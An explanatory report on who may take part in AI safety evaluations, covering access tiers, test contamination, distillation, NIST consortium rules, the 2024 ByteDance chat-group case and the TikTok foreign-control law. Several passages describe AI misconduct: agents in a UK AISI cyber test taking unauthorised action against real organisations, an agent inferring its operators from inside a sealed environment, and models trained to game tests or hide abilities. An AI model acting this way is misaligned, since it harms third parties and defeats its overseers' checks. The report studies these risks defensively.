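# Foreign-affiliated researchers in AI safety evaluation: who may take part, and the national-security dispute

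## What is AI safety evaluation, and what can a participant learn from it?

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what harm it could do or allow, and how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable systems run these tests themselves, and also bring in government institutes, specialist firms and university researchers for their skill and a degree of independence. These outsiders see things that the public does not, and some of them are citizens of a rival state or work for a company with owners there. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies therefore have to decide who may take part. In the United States, where the rival is usually China, those decisions have become a national-security dispute.

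In one evaluation in early 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) on two cyber ranges, which are private computer networks for practising attacks. In a test of this type, the model receives a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and tools, such as a command line, and then works alone. The testers record how many steps of the attack it completes before it stalls or reaches its computing limit. By early May, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

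Such a score is better evidence of danger than of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows the model can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more computing. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on computing changed the measured capability, and even how fast the whole field seemed to be moving. Anyone interpreting a score therefore needs to know the settings behind it.

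*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes four kinds of test. Dangerous-capability tests, like the one on the cyber ranges, measure what a model could do before anyone adds safety measures. Propensity tests look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as deception or sabotage. Safeguard tests attack the protective measures to see whether they hold. Uplift tests measure people's performance to find out how much a model helps somebody with bad intentions carry out a real task. The study, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts and received funding from Google, one of the companies whose models would be tested.

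### Who takes part

Developers do most of the testing and see the most while doing it, but Hurel and colleagues say commercial pressure is one reason they may miss things. A small industry of private evaluators has grown up alongside them. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such firms, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", but, as Hurel and colleagues complain, nobody has defined that phrase precisely.

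Governments also have their own testers. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as shown on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The new name matches a White House campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* The center's job is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Government testers can also draw on national-security expertise that private firms lack, an advantage that UK AISI pointed to in 2024. The institutes of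 several countries compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026.

Consortia and standards bodies mostly work on testing methods and leave the testing of particular models to others. NIST runs the largest American consortium, announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups, on subjects from evaluation methods to chemical and biological security. Members are organisations, and each signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract for working with a US federal laboratory. An individual researcher normally takes part as an employee of a member, so the employer's identity can matter as much as the researcher's own.

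### What each level of access reveals

Hurel and colleagues sort access to a model into three tiers. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or the ability to retrain the model on chosen data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model. A participant can also learn a good deal without any access to a model.

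Anyone can read published results, so taking part in an evaluation gives no extra access to them. A rival state can use them to see roughly what each model can do and how far its own industry lags. For instance, UK AISI and CAISI jointly reported in July 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Such a ranking might help a thief choose which model to steal, but it seems to do little other harm. Technical papers can reveal more. In October 2026 UK AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, a laboratory that publishes a description of its tool but withholds the software gets less protection than it expects.

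**Test methods** cover how testers set the tasks, what tools and computing they allow, and what counts as a pass. A participant learns how testers arrive at their scores. Much of this is deliberately public. UK AISI has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since April 2024, and NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for uplift tests. A rival state with good methods can test its own models properly, which most people in the field would welcome. But the skills needed to get the highest score out of a model also help people get the most use out of it, and a developer who knows how testers search for a dangerous ability has a better chance of hiding it.

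Leaking a test's unpublished questions and answers can ruin the test. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes the questions and answers, a model can repeat the answers from memory. This is called contamination. Suppose a model can really answer 40 per cent of a certain kind of question, but has memorised the answers to 30 leaked questions in a test of 100. It gets those 30 right, plus about 40 per cent of the other 70, and scores about 58. A correct answer no longer proves that the model has the ability being tested, because it may have memorised the answer.

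A developer that deliberately misused leaked questions could instead make its model look safer than it is, by training it to fail them or to refuse those exact requests and no others. Companies also test whether models behave as intended, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. Replacing a spoiled test is slow. UK AISI said in 2024 that its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build. In chemistry and biology, the answer key is itself sensitive, since a good marking scheme for a question about weapons contains part of what a weapon-maker would want to know.

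A participant who has access to a model through an interface can send prompts and read replies as a customer would, but often before the model's release. Early testing shows the participant what the model can do and which requests it refuses, perhaps weeks before the public finds out. A rival government could use that time to prepare, and its companies could adjust their plans. The government might also try to copy the model.

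The copying technique is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The copier sends the stronger model a very large number of prompts, stores the replies, and trains its own model on them until the two reply in much the same way. This doesn't require the original's weights or training data. The copier learns more from each prompt if it can see the probability the stronger model gave to every possible next word, not just the word chosen. Training then usually adjusts the copy's probabilities, *q*, toward the stronger model's, *p*, by reducing the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the words. The sum is zero only when the two sets match. Hurel and colleagues put these probabilities in the grey-box tier, since an ordinary black-box tester can only partly access them.

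An evaluator's account probably adds little to this danger if the model is already on sale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying. According to Hurel and colleagues, the complaint was about abuse of OpenAI's interface and involved no illegal or improper access. Distillation also takes many queries, which a developer can cap, or at least notice, on a tester's account. The risk is more serious when the model is unreleased or the tester can see the model's output probabilities.

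Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. Testers who want to know the most a model could do often need those protections removed. UK AISI has described disabling the filters as common practice in its field, and the resulting set-ups are not for sale. A participant with this access learns what the model can do without its safeguards and could, in principle, use it that way. A rival state with the same access would have a working tool for attacks without needing to steal or copy the model.

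Safeguard testers also learn where the protections fail. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI unpublished tools and details of their safeguards, which the institute said in 2025 had benefited its work. An attacker who obtained a list of weaknesses that the developer had not yet fixed could use it against every customer of the model at once.

**Model weights** are the numbers a model has learned, which together with its design make up the working model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without monitoring and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The developer cannot switch that copy off or take it back. This is the worst loss on the list, but also the easiest to avoid, because a developer can let a tester inspect the weights on its own computers without handing over a copy.

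Deeper access to a model allows better tests but also reveals more about the model, which makes it hard to decide how much access to give. Stephen Casper and others, cited by Hurel and colleagues, argue that black-box testers can misjudge why a model gave an answer because they know too little about its design.

There is little evidence that outside evaluators have leaked anything to a foreign state. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from settings other than evaluation. The former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage was an insider. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as an accidental exposure caused by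 inadequate protections. Arguments for exclusion therefore rest largely on what a participant *could* do. The danger may still be real, because companies disclose few incidents and a successful spy would not appear in a list of known cases.

### Influence over tests and standards

The second worry is that a participant could influence the results. Somebody has to decide which dangers a test covers, how much computing the model gets and what score counts as alarming, and those choices can favour one company or country even if nobody lies. For example, UK AISI found that a higher cap on computing changes the measured capability, so a participant who argued for a low cap on grounds of cost could make an employer's model look safer than it is.

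Choices like these can last because early drafts tend to become rules. One of the task groups in NIST's consortium writes "zero drafts", preliminary versions of standards that NIST then passes to the private bodies that decide the final text. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. A participant acting for a foreign government could press for a template that companies in that country already meet, or for leaving out a test that they would fail.

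Domestic companies have the same kind of motive to push for weak tests, and they have far more seats. Influence is also easier to detect than learning, because a participant has to propose a weak test in front of other experts, who can object and vote it down, while a participant who only listens and reports home may leave no trace. A rule against foreign participants therefore makes more sense for protecting secrets than for protecting the quality of a standard.

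### Four kinds of foreign tie

A foreign-affiliated researcher has a tie to another country through citizenship, funding, employer or the employer's ownership. People often don't distinguish between these ties, which makes it harder to judge cases such as the removal of a ByteDance employee from the US consortium in 2024.

Citizenship is a personal tie to a country, separate from any professional one. A Chinese citizen who has spent ten years at an American university may have no professional link with China, though a government can still put pressure on relatives at home. US export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This rule is based mainly on citizenship and exempts permanent residents.

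Employment creates a contractual tie. An American citizen on the staff of a Chinese company owes that company work and probably reports, and a passport check would miss this. Funding can create a looser tie. A British professor whose laboratory has a grant from a foreign ministry may have promised the ministry early access to results, or may have promised nothing, and only someone who reads the terms of the grant can tell which. Ownership creates a less direct tie. An engineer may be a US citizen working in California for a company that is registered in Delaware but belongs to a foreign parent that can direct it. The parent could ask for what the engineer learned, though it might never do so.

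One person can have any or all of the four ties. A researcher can end some of them by leaving a job or returning a grant, but can do little about a birthplace and nothing about who later buys the company.

### The case for openness, and limits built into the test

The case for letting foreign researchers take part is partly that few people can design a good test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and no country has all of them. Outside checking also works best when the checkers do not share an employer or a government with the people they check. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if they have to rest on opaque judgment, and a result that only one country's cleared staff have seen is opaque to everyone else. A government deciding whether to allow a foreign model into its hospitals or power stations has better reason to believe a test that its own experts helped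 to run, which is partly why institutes test models jointly. Some safety research may be worth sharing even between rivals, because both would suffer from an accident.

The organiser can also limit what the test lets out, whoever takes part, and recent events at UK AISI show how. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a cyber test. The models were working as agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The institute had run one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding it. The attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

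UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced three changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026): tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of the design of the tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. Most testing could then resume.

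These measures restrain AI agents, and UK AISI did not adopt them to screen researchers, but many of them would also restrict what people can do. A closed network makes it harder for a person or a program to send files out, and live monitoring can detect unusual behaviour by either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also written with agents in mind, recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that the organiser can quickly revoke. Hurel and colleagues apply similar principles to human evaluators, who would get only the access their task needs and lose it when the task ends.

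Technical limits can't keep everything from a participant. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent inside a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A curious person might learn as much. Some secrets are also short enough to remember. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, so a locked-down computer provides most of the protection they need. But a participant who has read an answer key or a way past a safeguard can remember it whatever the controls on the computer, so the organiser has to rely on having chosen the right person.

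## Why was a ByteDance researcher removed from a US safety group in 2024?

In March 2024 an employee of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, spent up to a week in an online discussion group for American AI safety experts. The group belonged to NIST's consortium, used the workplace chat service Slack and had about 850 users. Satter (2024), in *US standards body says ByteDance researcher wrongly added to AI safety groupchat*, reported the case for Reuters on 18 March.

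NIST told Reuters that a member of the consortium had added the researcher as a volunteer. ByteDance was not a member. Once NIST learned where she worked, it removed her "for violating the consortium's code of conduct on misrepresentation". Her LinkedIn profile placed her in California. Neither she nor ByteDance responded to Reuters, so the public account comes entirely from NIST and one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

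An earlier version of Satter's story reported that NIST itself had added the researcher, believing she was a volunteer. In the later version, a member let her in. The later version's correction note mentions only a word missing from the consortium's name. The later version is safer to rely on, but who let her in still matters for judging the rules.

NIST gave misrepresentation as the reason for the researcher's removal. It did not cite her nationality or accuse her of spying, and Reuters did not report her nationality. Her only foreign ties on record are her job and, through it, her employer's Chinese ownership.

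It is not clear what the misrepresentation was. She may have hidden her employer, or she may have told the member who invited her, who then failed to pass it on. Perhaps nobody asked, and NIST later decided that she should have mentioned it. She could also have been volunteering in her own time, in which case the only fault was an omission by her or somebody else.

Still, it clearly mattered that her employer was ByteDance. Reuters' unnamed source said that her appearance had "raised eyebrows" in the consortium because the company was not a member and because TikTok was at the centre of a national debate over whether the Chinese government could use it to spy on Americans or manipulate them. The week before, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The first reason would apply to an employee of any non-member company, but the second would apply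 almost only to ByteDance employees. It is unclear whether NIST would have acted as quickly against an undeclared employee of an American bank.

Neither NIST nor Reuters said what she read or posted, but judging from the setting, the harm was probably small. The consortium was drawing up guidelines for the safe use of AI and helping researchers find and fix security weaknesses in their models, so about the worst thing she could plausibly have seen was a discussion of an unfixed weakness. But the consortium had around 200 member organisations at the time, and a careful company would not post a real secret where 850 Slack users could read it. The work had also only begun in January, and the members did not meet in person until December 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* page. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that she had access to a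 model.

NIST also runs open discussion groups, such as the Slack channel for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project that adapts the agency's catalogue of security measures to AI systems. The channel welcomes "all interested parties" who accept a code of conduct, and its administrators can remove anyone who breaks it. The consortium's workspace was different because NIST had formed the consortium from organisations that had signed a contract.

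### The rules in March 2024

NIST set few conditions for joining its AI safety consortium. Its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), opened membership to all interested organisations that could contribute expertise, products, data or models, and offered places first come, first served. Applicants sent a letter giving their address, a contact, the role they hoped to play, their expertise and the tools or data they would bring. NIST did not ask in the notice who owned the applicant, and it promised that the work would be "open and transparent".

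NIST had received over 600 letters from applicants by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It then closed applications. The consortium started with about 200 members, so most applicants were still outside it in the spring. There is no public sign that ByteDance was among those applicants. If it had not applied by January, it had missed the ordinary way to join.

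Foreign ownership did not in itself rule out membership, though NIST might have treated Chinese ownership differently. The founding list that NIST (2024) published in February includes the British oil company BP, the Australian design-software company Canva, the Canadian AI developer Cohere, and Hitachi Vantara Federal, which belongs to a Japanese group. It includes no well-known Chinese company.

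Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. NIST's December 2023 template for the consortium set a membership fee of $1,000 a year and called for each member to name its project team. Several of its articles bear on what an outsider could have learned. Article 4.5 covered results that the consortium had not yet published. Article 4.6 excluded national-security testing of specific models from the consortium, so the work of most interest to a foreign intelligence service was supposed to happen elsewhere. Article 7.6 dealt with export control.

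These articles bound only organizations that had signed a CRADA, and ByteDance had not signed one. If its employee had shared unpublished results with the company, NIST could have complained to the member that let her in, but it would have had no claim against ByteDance under the CRADA.

Article 6.3 comes closest to a rule about foreign ownership. It allowed NIST to end the agreement if control of a member passed to a foreign company or government, but termination was not automatic. The article applied only to a change of control. It would have covered the sale of an American start-up to a foreign buyer, but not BP's continued foreign ownership, since BP was already foreign when it joined. This makes sense if NIST expected to have foreign-controlled members and wanted to review a member again only when its owner changed.

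The statute behind these contracts, section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, also allows foreign partners. It lets federal laboratories make agreements with companies, universities, foundations, local governments and "other persons", and excludes no nationality. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money. When choosing partners, its director must give special consideration to small firms and prefer business units located in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially there. This preference depends on the unit's location, so an American branch of a foreign company can qualify.

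For a partner "subject to the control of a foreign company or government", the director must also consider, as appropriate, whether that foreign government lets American organisations enter into the same kind of agreement. This reciprocity test is a matter of trade policy. It doesn't show whether a country is an intelligence threat, since a country that poses a serious threat could open its laboratories to Americans and a harmless one could keep them closed.

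If ByteDance had applied from its offices in California, the location would have counted in its favour, although a promise to manufacture in America means little for a committee that writes test methods. The director would then have considered how China treats American organisations that want similar agreements. Poor treatment would have been a reason to refuse, but the statute does not require the director to refuse, or a laboratory to accept anybody, so in practice NIST could have decided either way. The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to disapprove or change an agreement, and must explain any such decision to the laboratory in writing.

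The security provisions come mainly from an executive order that President Reagan signed in April 1987, which the U.S. Code (2011) prints beside the statute. The order covers agreements with foreign persons and with organisations that a foreign company or government controls, directly or indirectly. Agencies must consider reciprocity here too, and whether the foreign government protects American intellectual property. If the research involves technology under national-security export controls, they must also consider whether that government does enough to stop the technology reaching prohibited destinations. The order lists membership of COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, as one way of showing this. An agency head may also leave out any technology whose transfer would harm national security.

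So 1980s law gave NIST grounds for caution about a Chinese partner, at least where controlled technology was involved. But these provisions all concern which organisations NIST signs agreements with, and none covers an individual who joins a chat group as someone's volunteer.

### The rules since May 2026

The consortium was mostly out of public view after 2024. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the May 2026 announcement as the first news of it in some time, and criticized NIST for sharing no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This lack of public information is one reason outsiders cannot say much about what the ByteDance employee might have seen.

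NIST (2026) renewed the invitation on 29 May in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (91 FR 32007). Membership is still open to every interested organisation with something to contribute. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they did have to sign an amendment to their contracts. The basic offer is much the same as in 2023, but NIST has spelled out the conditions in more detail.

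NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026. It screens and verifies every applicant, American or foreign, before inviting it to sign. The FAQs refer only to "internal processes and procedures", so an applicant cannot tell whether NIST looks at shareholders, funding, staff or all of these. NIST may treat a British university very differently from a company with a Chinese parent, although both receive the same public instructions.

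The rules on individuals are much more specific. Nobody can join in a personal capacity. A member must name in its CRADA everyone who takes part, including people who help informally, temporarily or provisionally, and those who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or the other members. To add someone, the member requests an amendment, and NIST verifies the change and issues the document. The new person can't take part until NIST has returned a fully signed copy.

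These checks on people can come some time after NIST's check on the organisation, because an organisation can apply before it has chosen its project team. The application form, which NIST last updated in October 2026, has a field for organisations based outside the United States and another for the project team, where applicants can type "UNKNOWN".

According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, any national-security research will take place in separate groups. NIST alone will decide which eligible members may join them, and additional research-security requirements will apply. NIST was to set the requirements for classified and other national-security work after the launch.

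It is hard to tell exactly where the ordinary work stops. One of the six regular task groups is to work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on weaknesses in large language models. NIST says the aim is to make the models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Another group deals with chemical and biological security. Foreign members could reasonably wonder whether they can join these groups, and American officials whether to let them.

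NIST has also become stricter about what members say in public. They may describe their membership only in set wording, and must submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publishing them. The 2023 notice included a promise of "open and transparent" work, but the current application page does not. NIST has removed AI safety, fairness and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) from the list of expertise it wants, and added security vulnerabilities.

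Foreign organisations are still members. NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, has about 190 entries, including the Indian company Infosys, the British security company Darktrace, a research institute at Queen Mary University of London, the University of Genoa, and two Swiss companies, LatticeFlow and Modulos. Canva and Cohere are still listed. BP is no longer listed, and neither ByteDance nor TikTok appears. The total is well below the 280 or more that NIST gave for the old consortium, possibly because some original members have not signed the amendment.

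### Which rules would have kept her out

The rule most likely to have prevented the 2024 case is that every helper must appear in the contract. A member that wanted the ByteDance employee's help would have had to send NIST her name and wait, and NIST could have asked where she worked or looked her up. Reuters found her LinkedIn profile, and if it named her employer, a few minutes of searching would have been enough to learn where she worked.

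But the 2023 template already required members to name their project teams, and she got in anyway. Perhaps the member thought a volunteer did not count as part of the team, a reading that the 2026 wording rules out. Or perhaps nobody compared the Slack users with the names in the contracts, in which case better wording would not have helped. The rule works only if somebody checks each invitation against those names before sending it. If the earlier version of the Reuters story was right and NIST added her itself, a check by NIST would have mattered more than anything in the members' contracts.

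A determined liar is harder to stop. NIST said the 2024 case involved misrepresentation, and a person who conceals an employer from colleagues could also conceal it on a form. The naming rule gives NIST a chance to discover the lie, but whether it does depends on how thoroughly it checks. NIST has good reason not to publish every detail of its checks, since that would help people evade them, but outsiders therefore have to take their quality on trust.

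Screening the applicants would probably have made no difference. No one has reported that ByteDance tried to become a member, and the organisation that brought its employee in might have passed any reasonable check. Article 6.3 would not have helped either, because no one has reported a change in control of that organisation. The separate national-security groups would have left her in the general workspace, though they would limit what a similar visitor could learn today. The code of conduct did give NIST a reason to remove her within days, but by then she had been able to read anything in the channels she could open.

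The naming rule can delay honest participants. If a member needs a virologist for two weeks, the amendment to add one may take longer than the work itself. In July 2026, NIST was telling members that it would issue amendments for new team members only after it had finished the current round of contract changes. Some useful people will not bother to join. This burden seems reasonable for work on biological weapons but somewhat excessive for a template that NIST intends to publish.

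NIST did not necessarily write the rule because of the incident. The FAQs do not mention the incident, and a laboratory would have other reasons to want a full list of names. Under section 3710a, a partner can keep the title to an invention that its own employee made alone, and the government normally receives a free licence to use it. Ownership is much less clear if the inventor is a volunteer who works for another company, and any lawyer drafting the contract would want to avoid that problem.

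A ban on Chinese citizens might not have covered her, since nobody has reported her citizenship. A ban on people who work for Chinese-controlled companies fits the case better, but to apply one, NIST would have had to find out who employed her and define control in a way that covered an employee in California who may have worked for an American subsidiary. Section 3710a refers to foreign control but does not define it.

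## When does foreign ownership count as foreign control? The TikTok case

In April 2024, a month after NIST removed a ByteDance employee from its consortium's chat group, Congress passed a law that defined foreign control and named ByteDance. The company had 270 days to sell TikTok's American business, or the app would be banned. The law set off a long public argument about when a foreign owner makes a company dangerous.

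TikTok had more than 170 million American users. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok Inc., which ran the app in the United States, was registered and headquartered in California. Its ultimate parent, ByteDance, was a privately held company with operations in China, where it developed and maintained the algorithm that chose which videos users saw. TikTok Inc. was therefore legally an American company, and the dispute was over what ByteDance could make it do.

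### Two fears and the evidence for them

American officials feared that China could use data collected through TikTok to track federal employees, prepare blackmail and spy on companies. Congress cited public reports that the app gathered users' phone numbers, precise locations, private messages and viewing habits. Users who shared their phone's contact list also gave TikTok the names, photos and job titles of people who might never have opened the app.

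They also feared that a government in control of TikTok's recommendation system could secretly favour one side of a political dispute. The system chooses videos for each user based on what that user has watched, followed and commented on, and the company promotes or demotes some videos for business reasons. Political favouritism would be hard to notice because every user sees a different feed. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that TikTok has denied both accusations.

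Both fears depend on Chinese law. The Court quoted a House committee report that described laws requiring ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with Chinese intelligence work and to ensure that the government can access and control private data the company holds. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens as well as organisations to assist. The text of these laws doesn't show how often officials use them, but a company that received a demand for help would find it hard to refuse and would have good reason not to disclose it.

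The public evidence of what China could do through TikTok was much stronger than the evidence of what it had done. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. The government said ByteDance had refused to stop sending American users' data to China to train the algorithm, and that outsiders would struggle to monitor what passed between the two companies. It also pointed to China's long record of collecting large datasets on Americans by other means.

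The clearest known misuse of TikTok data served the company's own interests. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees trying to find the source of press leaks had obtained TikTok data on journalists. They had checked the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, to see whether any had been near staff suspected of leaking. ByteDance parted with the four employees involved, two in China and two in the United States. The episode showed that insiders in either country could use the data against particular people, but it did not show that the Chinese government had asked for anything.

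On the public record, the claim that Beijing would one day make such a request was therefore a prediction. The government also gave the courts classified evidence, which TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court said it had decided the case without that evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether it contained proof of past spying or only more predictions.

### What the April 2024 law required

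The US government had tried other remedies first. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance and then ordered the company to sell. Federal courts blocked the ban because it exceeded his powers. In 2021 and 2022, officials under President Biden negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement but concluded that its proposal would not reduce the risk enough. According to Gordon, the best-known version, Project Texas, would have stored American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine the code.

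The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (a note in Title 15 of the U.S. Code) took effect against TikTok on 19 January 2025. It forbids app stores to distribute or update the app and hosting companies to support it, but doesn't punish people for using it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each user who gains access as a result of a violation, so a company that kept the app available to all 170 million American users could owe up to $850 billion.

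Under the Act, a company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It is a foreign person with its domicile, headquarters, principal place of business or legal registration in an adversary country. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- Foreign persons of that kind own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, alone or in combination.
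- It is subject to the direction or control of anyone who meets either of the other two conditions.

The 20 per cent condition adds up separate holdings, so two Chinese companies with 10 per cent each would meet it together. The direction-or-control condition has no minimum share and can extend the definition down a chain of companies. If a Chinese company owns 20 per cent of an American firm, and that firm owns 51 per cent of a second one and runs it, both American firms count as foreign-controlled, although the Chinese company's economic interest in the second is only about 10 per cent (0.20 × 0.51). The law does not define "stake", so it is unclear whether votes, profits or shares count when they differ.

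The law applied to TikTok regardless of these calculations, because Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the text. For any other app with more than a million monthly users, the President would have to find, after a public notice and a report to Congress, that the app is under foreign control and poses a significant threat to national security. The law excludes apps whose main purpose is posting product, business or travel reviews.

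TikTok could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the President to find two things. The first is that the sale ends foreign-adversary control, which is why the 20 per cent threshold mattered to ByteDance. The second is that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. A seller that kept no stake could therefore still fail by continuing to help run the algorithm.

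### TikTok v. Garland

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later, with no dissents.

The Court assumed without deciding that a law about who owns a company can raise a free-speech question, since an effective ban on TikTok would burden the speech of 170 million people. Justice Sotomayor thought this law plainly did, because TikTok expresses itself by selecting and arranging videos.

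The next question was the standard of review, which is how strong a justification the government needed. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target speech for its content. It requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and most laws reviewed this way fail. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. The law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

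The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because keeping Americans' personal information away from China has nothing to do with what anyone says on TikTok, and because TikTok could not have avoided the law by changing what it showed. The users and the company objected that the law singled out one speaker. The Court replied that TikTok's size, the data it held and its exposure to a foreign adversary justified the special treatment.

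TikTok's main factual reply was that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways to get the same information. The Court held that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions about national security, and that Congress's prediction here was a reasonable inference from the evidence. TikTok lost on this point even though the Court did not claim to know that its reply was wrong, and nobody had shown publicly that what Congress feared had happened.

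The company also argued that Congress could have used milder measures, such as disclosure rules, limits on data sharing or the security agreement it had offered, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the mildest measure that would work. The Court described the law as a conditional ban, since TikTok could stay if ByteDance sold it. That is formally correct but rather generous, because the government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible.

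The Supreme Court upheld the law without relying on Congress's second motive, preventing hidden steering. TikTok argued that this motive was content-based, tainted the whole law and should trigger strict scrutiny. The Court declined to decide whether it was content-based, because it found that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. It cited the House report's emphasis on data and the large majorities in both chambers. The appeals court had accepted both motives as compelling, but the Supreme Court left the argument about steering open.

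The users reasonably objected to this reasoning that if Congress cared only about data, it had no need to forbid cooperation on the algorithm. The Court answered that ByteDance trained the algorithm in China on American users' data, so cooperating on the algorithm also meant sharing data. This was a fair description of TikTok in 2025, but the answer is weaker if an American company trains the algorithm on American servers, as the later joint venture says it will.

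Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the Court had not relied on the risk of content manipulation to justify the law, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He found the government's argument about data persuasive. In his view, warning labels would not protect people who appear in someone else's contact list, and the threat of an American prison sentence would not deter a Chinese agent. He did not know whether the law would work, since a determined adversary might find another app.

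The revised edition of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025) lists the outside groups that filed arguments. Two free-speech organisations, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, asked the Court to rule for TikTok. Former national-security officials and a group of states led by Montana supported the government.

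The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, agreed that TikTok's data practices were a threat, but argued that acting against one company would do little for privacy when so many others abuse personal data (McBrien, 2025, *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws*). TikTok had used a similar point to question the government's motives, and the Court replied that a government may deal with part of a problem first.

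The justices stressed that their decision was narrow, partly because they had little time to consider the case. A law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. The ruling therefore does not establish that Chinese ownership alone justifies a restriction.

### The joint venture of January 2026

ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline when the deadline arrived. President Trump, who had just returned to office, then postponed enforcement repeatedly, although the Act allowed one extension of at most 90 days. On 25 September 2025 he signed an executive order that treated a proposed deal as a qualified divestiture, as TechInformed reported. The new company was formed on 22 January 2026.

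The joint venture's founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists the main shareholdings. The American investment firm Silver Lake, the American software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX hold 15 per cent each. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, just under the legal threshold of 20 per cent. According to TechInformed, an internal memo from December assigns 5 per cent to other new investors and the remaining 30.1 per cent to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors.

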